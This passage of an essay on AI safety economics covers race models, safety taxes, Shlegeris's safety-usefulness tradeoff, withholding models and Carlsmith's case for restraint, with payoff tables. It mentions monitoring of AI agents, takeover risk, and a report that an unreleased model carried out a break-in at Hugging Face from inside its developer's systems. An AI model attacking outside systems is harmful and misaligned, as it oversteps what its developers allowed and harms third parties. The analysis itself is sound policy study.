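or on full safety if the formula gives more than 1. At that level, no team can do better by changing its own safety alone. These are the chances of disaster when µ is 1:

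| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, knowing more makes the race more dangerous because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams, merging teams and making agreements. The model assumes one race with one winner, whereas AI companies release many systems and share the market, so its percentages are not forecasts. It still shows that teams can take large risks even though all of them want to avoid a disaster.

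The safety tax may also change as AI improves. *Safety tax functions*, another EA Forum post, treats the tax as varying with a technology's capability. For AI, the tax may be highest when systems are somewhat more capable than people. Less capable systems have fewer ways to cause a global catastrophe. By the time systems are vastly more capable, researchers may have worked out how to make them safe, with help from earlier AI. In between, AI might speed up capability research more than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure.

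This is a conjecture, and a new kind of AI could make the old safety methods useless at any stage. But if it is right, a market that can bear today's safety tax may not be able to bear the tax a few years from now. AI might also make agreements easier to negotiate and check, which would help if it happened before the tax peaked.

### Spending a limited safety budget

A developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by Buck Shlegeris, describes two options for people who want more safety. They can invent methods that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, which moves the safety-usefulness frontier outward, or they can persuade the developer to accept a larger loss, which moves the developer along the existing frontier.

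Suppose a developer will give up 10 points of usefulness and has three measures to choose from:

| Measure | Usefulness lost | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the company's own AI agents | 4 | 6 |
| Protect the model's parameters from theft | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse to write violent stories | 6 | 1 |

The developer should choose the first two, which together reduce risk by 11 points and usefulness by 9. A way to monitor agents with less loss of usefulness would leave more of the usefulness budget for something else.

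Shlegeris thinks the model works well when the developer shares the concerns of the people asking for safety but is under pressure to move fast, or when concerned employees can negotiate for the measures they consider most effective. In the first case, a stronger developer would tend to spend more on safety, because it would gain less from extra speed. This gives some support to the idea that losing customers can make a careful developer less safe. Shlegeris adds that the effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances spread to competitors.

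The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A developer that wants to satisfy regulators, staff or the public will choose the measures they favor, even if those measures remove little risk. In the example, public anger about violent stories could make the developer adopt the third measure. The system would then be less useful and less safe, with 4 points of usefulness left, enough only for monitoring, and 7 points of risk removed instead of 11.

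A legal limit on total risk would in theory leave the developer free to find the most efficient measures. Shlegeris doubts that governments will adopt such a limit. He expects companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, which regulators would find insane if they believed it. If a company does meet such a limit, he expects the risk assessment to be wrong. He therefore recommends judging proposals partly by how easily outsiders can check them and how likely companies are to adopt them. That is sensible advice for a campaigner, but the measures companies adopt as a result may be far from the best available trade-off between safety and usefulness.

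### Withholding the model

A constraint may be intended solely to make a model useless for some work. If even the safest version of a model is too dangerous to sell, its usefulness to customers is irrelevant. Withholding the model is the strictest constraint because it gives the public no access to the model's abilities.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Given the number of sources, the concern is not limited to a few people, but we can't tell from it what share of employees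 agree.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in supports that point, because Mills says an unreleased model was responsible. An unreleased model may still write code, run experiments and attack other companies' computers from inside its developer's systems.

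Withholding a model can also keep its abilities out of circulation only briefly. If Zhipu's model really matched Mythos Preview after five months, Anthropic's decision delayed general access to those skills by about that long. The delay was still valuable because it gave Mozilla and other defenders time to fix flaws. A constraint can therefore prevent real harm even if a substitute appears a few months later, contrary to the substitution argument. Some insiders favor a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models private but sell products that use them for science, mathematics and business.

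Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a broader case for restraint. He argues that safety research takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios humanity will survive only if developers slow down enough to do it. Anyone who accepts this but rejects all restraint is, he argues, in effect planning to die in those scenarios. A company with a lead can slow down alone, but only while the lead lasts. It can also drop out of the race, though the remaining developers would still pose a danger.

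Delaying AI can also do harm. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than misaligned AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would end both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of that size is quite achievable for at least the first few years of delay. The calculation assumes that governments can start and end a slowdown sensibly, but Carlsmith warns that enforcing one could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

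### When every competitor bears the cost

A law that applies to every seller changes the substitution argument because customers can no longer legally buy a less safe system. It can also lower a usefulness floor that depends on what rivals offer. A hospital that requires a system to complete 60% of its tasks because a rival system completes 65% might accept 40% if nobody could sell anything better. But capability has still collapsed for a virologist who needs answers that every legal model withholds. The law only makes the virologist less likely to turn to a more dangerous system.

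Carlsmith is more optimistic about national regulation than about international agreements. He thinks AI companies should have to make a detailed case for safety, as nuclear plants and airlines do, and get a neutral third party's approval before proceeding. Such a law would be hard to enforce for open-weight models. As the House committees point out, a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

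Countries also compete, and the terms of an agreement between them must depend on why they are racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how supporters of a race see it. In their view, each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In that case, an agreement would need penalties strong enough to make cheating unattractive.

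Carlsmith argues that the danger of AI can remove the temptation to race alone. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose you value a future led by your country at 1, one led by the rival at 0.5, a balanced one at 0.75, and extinction at 0. If both rush, assume each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for your country are:

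| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Here, rushing is better only if the rival rushes. If the rival sees the situation the same way, both countries will hold back as long as each is confident that the other will. An agreement would mainly have to provide that confidence, for example through data center inspections. With Carlsmith's risk figures, holding back is the better response to a cautious rival as long as you value a future led by the rival at more than about 0.11.

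However, both countries have to believe in the danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero may race whatever others do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the supporters' view of the race, and argue that a country can use cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, to influence whether its rival races. Evidence about the danger could therefore have some of the effect of a treaty, because it would change how much each side expects to gain by racing, even before anyone agreed on penalties.
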